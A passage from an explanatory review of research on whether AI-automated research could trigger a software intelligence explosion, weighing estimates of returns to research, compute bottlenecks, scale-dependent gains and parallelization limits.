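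Direct comparisons still point to rapid improvement. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b clearly outperforms GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, though both were trained with the same amount of computing power. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. A rate of 10× a year is harder to accept over long periods, because it would mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart and don't have radically different designs. Ho thinks much of the improvement came from better training data. If so, counting only researchers and chips misses an important input, since leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data.

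### The case for r above 1

Eth and Davidson make the fullest case that r probably exceeds 1. They start from Erdil and colleagues' results, giving most weight to the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which they say to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

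Eth and Davidson then argue that these figures leave out two kinds of progress. First, developers can improve a finished model through further training, better tools or faster operation, and those gains multiply the gains from better initial training. They think this could as much as double r. Second, new systems can do things that older ones could not do at any price. Efficiency measures largely miss this progress, and including it might double r again. With both adjustments, their best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

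A third adjustment instead lowers the range, to between 0.5 and 2. It assumes a fixed stock of chips, whereas past software progress took place while computing power was growing rapidly.

Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits, but they see no reason for those limits to lie just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Human abilities vary widely, and such systems will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be plenty of room for improvement.

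The argument that existing measures miss some progress is sound, but the size of the adjustments is a matter of judgement. Any one of the possible doublings would be enough to move r from 0.8 to 1.6. Counting more kinds of progress also requires counting the effort behind them. If work on post-training has grown faster than the rest of the field, including it would raise the denominator of r as well as the numerator, and r might rise much less than Eth and Davidson suppose.

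### Problems with the data

Ideas often come from outside the field whose researchers are being counted. Many language models use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and owe much to work on computer vision. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem when they considered studying the falling price of light, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed and they could not construct a measure of research that covered everything relevant.

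Leaving out some researchers distorts r only if their numbers grew at a different rate from the rest. That probably happened in AI, since staff and computing power have likely grown more slowly in universities than at OpenAI. Including universities would therefore lower the growth of effort and raise r. If total effort had grown at a rate of 0.9 instead of 1.15, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r would rise from 0.96 to 1.2. The correction would be smaller if academic ideas seldom work at the scale of the largest models.

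Counting papers gives more weight to researchers who publish more, but it treats all papers as equally valuable and does not directly measure the work of people who train models inside companies. The estimate of r also depends on how broadly the field is defined. In a young field, a narrow count of specialists usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base, so the narrow count gives a lower r for the same progress.

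An average growth rate also doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates for AI use the efficiency of training models, not of running them. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of that fall came from better hardware, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two kinds of efficiency.

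Better records would reduce these errors, but they would still describe human research. Even OpenAI's weighted inputs only roughly tripled each year. Full automation could bring a much larger jump, so a precise estimate of r from past data might not hold afterward.

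## Could scarce computing power or poor coordination stall the loop?

The threshold of r = 1 comes from a model in which research effort doubles whenever the number of AI researchers doubles. But researchers need chips for their experiments, and some of their best ideas have shown their full benefit only in very large training runs. A million AI researchers would also need enough useful work to do at the same time. If the stock of chips is fixed, better software doesn't automatically solve any of these problems.

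### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, which is separate from the computing power that runs AI researchers. More careful thinking can replace some of it, because it helps researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. But many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to test them in large models.

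How much a shortage of experiments would matter depends on how computing power and labour combine to produce research effort. A common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function, which gives each input a fixed weight. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of about two-thirds for compute, it reads:

E = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3)

Here K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Doubling both doubles E, but doubling labour alone raises E by only 26%. If K stays fixed while L grows in step with software efficiency, r falls to a third of its original value, so progress accelerates only if r started above 3. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 falls to about 0.3, and the value of 2, which corresponds to software improving tenfold a year, falls to about 0.7.

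The weight of two-thirds comes from OpenAI's spending, but researchers' guesses imply a smaller weight. Forethought cites interviews by the forecasting project AI 2027, in which researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Since 10^(−0.22) is about 0.6, this implies a weight of 0.22, or 0.37 if λ is 0.6. The threshold for r would then be between 1.3 and 1.6 instead of 3. However, the researchers were guessing about a situation they had not experienced.

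In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. A stricter formula removes that possibility:

E = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), or 0.71 when ρ = −0.4. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one sets a ceiling. To find the ceiling, set K and L to 1 at today's levels and let L grow without limit. The term L^(−0.4) shrinks to zero, which leaves:

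E = (½)^(1/−0.4) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

Even unlimited researchers would therefore speed up progress at most about sixfold, or less than threefold if λ is 0.6. This limit depends heavily on ρ, as the table shows for equal weights.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 1,000 times | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | no limit |
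| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |

Davidson, who thinks a software intelligence explosion is possible, agrees with a critic of the formula that history is evidence against the last row. The ratio of compute to labour in AI has changed by orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, one should have become a hard bottleneck by now and the other nearly worthless. Yet companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers still ask for more compute. Davidson concludes that ρ in this formula should be above −0.2, which puts the ceiling at 32 times or higher.

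Sceptics can still argue for a low ceiling if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the leading models. The scarce input is then the number of such experiments a company can run. Davidson guesses that this number has shrunk slightly over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the compute for experiments. If so, the historical argument is much weaker.

The same critic offers a thought experiment that Davidson considers probably the strongest argument against this version. A company has the same chips as OpenAI, but its staff think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only about as good as OpenAI's median one. On the sceptics' view, more chips would be useless to this company because its staff could not keep up with the chips they already had. Davidson finds that hard to believe, since the company could still search automatically through many designs or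 run all its experiments at large scale. But Davidson does not consider the argument decisive.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. This is the percentage by which compute per employee rises for each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages. When they measured raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour easy substitutes. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results conflict because a unit of compute became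 much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to them.

Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, a software intelligence explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

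Their data are too weak to show which of the two results is right. They had 27 yearly observations, and they assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went into final training runs, which would make the ratio of research to training compute nine to one. The error matters only if the true ratio changed over time. In that case the second result could be badly wrong, because the number of near-frontier experiments would have changed too.

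### Gains that depend on the size of training runs

A fixed stock of chips would also limit the size of training runs. Some improvements, called scale-dependent innovations, help more when training uses more computing power. The main example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM design after 2017.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and Transformers and measured how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer. In the first version of their paper, the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3× to 26× as training compute rose thirtyfold. The revised version gives 7.9× and 29×. Most of the other changes they tested helped by less than a factor of two, and later refinements to the Transformer gave roughly the same benefit at every scale they tried.

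This could make past software progress look faster than it was. Suppose a developer discovers nothing new after the Transformer and trains a larger one each year. Each model's lead over an LSTM trained with the same compute is larger than the last one's, so measured software efficiency keeps rising although the software hasn't changed. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of increasingly large modern models would show efficiency gains of 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but none compared with a standard Transformer.

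They then extrapolated their results to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, in line with the 2023 trend among notable models, and accounted for a total gain of 3,360× over an LSTM. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of about 1,300, and everything else a factor of only 2.6. If the gains depend on scale, they would stop growing once training runs did. Standard estimates of r attribute these gains to researchers, so Ho, in the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, thinks the estimates overstate the returns to research. Fixed compute could also make new innovations harder to find, because a method that works very well at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

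The first of Ho's two main reservations is about the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, while the conclusions concern training runs of up to 10^23, and the pattern may not hold that far beyond the experiments. The total has already changed a good deal. Ho quotes more than 20,000× from the first version of the paper. That figure is for a somewhat larger training run than the 3,360×, but the gap still shows how fragile the extrapolation is.

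Ho's other reservation is that the experiments did not test better training data, which may explain much of the progress. Models improved in the year before Ho's review without much growth in training compute, and better data seems a more likely cause than scale. AI researchers might be able to keep improving data without more chips, for example by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning. But gains from data could also depend on scale.

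AI researchers might also discover methods that bring large gains at the existing scale. Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already. People's failure to find them is weaker evidence about what millions of expert-level AIs could find. Ho came to think an explosion was less likely, but did not conclude that compute bottlenecks rule it out.

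### How many researchers can work at once?

The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way, but it sets no upper limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. At λ = 0.6, a millionfold increase in researchers would raise the pace of progress about 4,000-fold at once. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

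Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, adds what he calls "parallelization technology" to the model. This covers the tools and methods that let researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example. Effective research effort is then limited by whichever is smaller, the supply of research inputs or the amount this technology can put to use.

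If r is below 1 on historical data, progress on fixed inputs does not explode in this model either. If r is above 1, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with research inputs, the standard result holds and progress explodes.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the software itself, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
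- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Some limits on parallel work would remain even with more chips. Many computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes a technical advance such as faster chips. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

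Coordination may be easier for AI systems doing research than for human researchers. A new copy of a model has the same knowledge as the others from the start, doesn't need years of education, and can share code and experiment logs directly. It also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. For these reasons, Trammell expects a large one-time improvement in coordination. At present, though, copies of a model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human ones.

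Past growth is weak evidence about this limit because, in Trammell's view, a shortage of research inputs usually held progress back before the limit could. Progress could also be fast despite a limit on speed. If each trip around the feedback loop took three months and made software ten times as efficient, it would become 10,000 times as efficient in a year.

### More AIs or smarter AIs

Crowding comes mainly from the number of researchers, so making them faster or smarter partly avoids it. In Forethought's model, having 30 times as many AI researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8, while making each one think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 5.5.

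The standard model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this assumption and divides research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much of that work it does per unit of computing power.

An explosion requires two kinds of returns to exceed 1. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour must more than double, and so must the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research output. Greater efficiency increases the supply of AI labour, but the tasks that only people can do eventually limit output. With the paper's elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, and on 90% of the tasks at most about 370-fold. Greater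 capability raises the ceiling by letting AI do more tasks, but the same chips must then cover those extra tasks without providing any more labour.

The paper estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, it uses METR's time horizons and assumes that research work has the same spread of task lengths as METR's tests. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but the paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, so the cost of running AI looks more likely to hold back the loop than the range of tasks AI can do.

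The model leaves out experiment compute. Giving experiments a weight of two-thirds would cut the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.4. The model also treats better-than-human skill at a task only as extra efficiency, so it can't represent an explosion driven by AIs that choose research directions better than any person.

### How fast could progress become?

Forethought imagines a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Surveys and simple models mostly suggested that software progress would then be 5 to 28 times as fast. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains. Even the strict formula with ρ = −0.4 allows a speed-up of nearly five times, so progress could still speed up a lot at first under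 a severe compute bottleneck.

Forethought puts the chance that progress would keep accelerating after the jump at about 60%, based on a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Unlike Ho and Whitfill's 0.96, Forethought's r includes a modest allowance for fixed compute. Adding gains from capability and post-training had brought Forethought's r to 4. Forethought then cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer move on to larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before full automation. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds would have cut the 4 to 1.3 at the first step, and the second step would then have taken it below 1. The forecast of further acceleration therefore depends on experiments mattering much less than OpenAI's budget suggests.

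Forethought estimates a probability of about 60% that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about 20% that it would make more than ten. These are years at the recent pace, which includes progress from growing compute. Ho is more doubtful, and gives about 15% to software efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a year. That is about five years of progress on Forethought's scale, so Forethought's probability for it would be between 20% and 60%. Ho expects automation to speed up progress, but also expects strong compute bottlenecks.

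Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could surge and then stall. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part eventually needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. But they also point out that a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips, so the stock of chips need not stay fixed for long. In a summary for METR, two of them wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.
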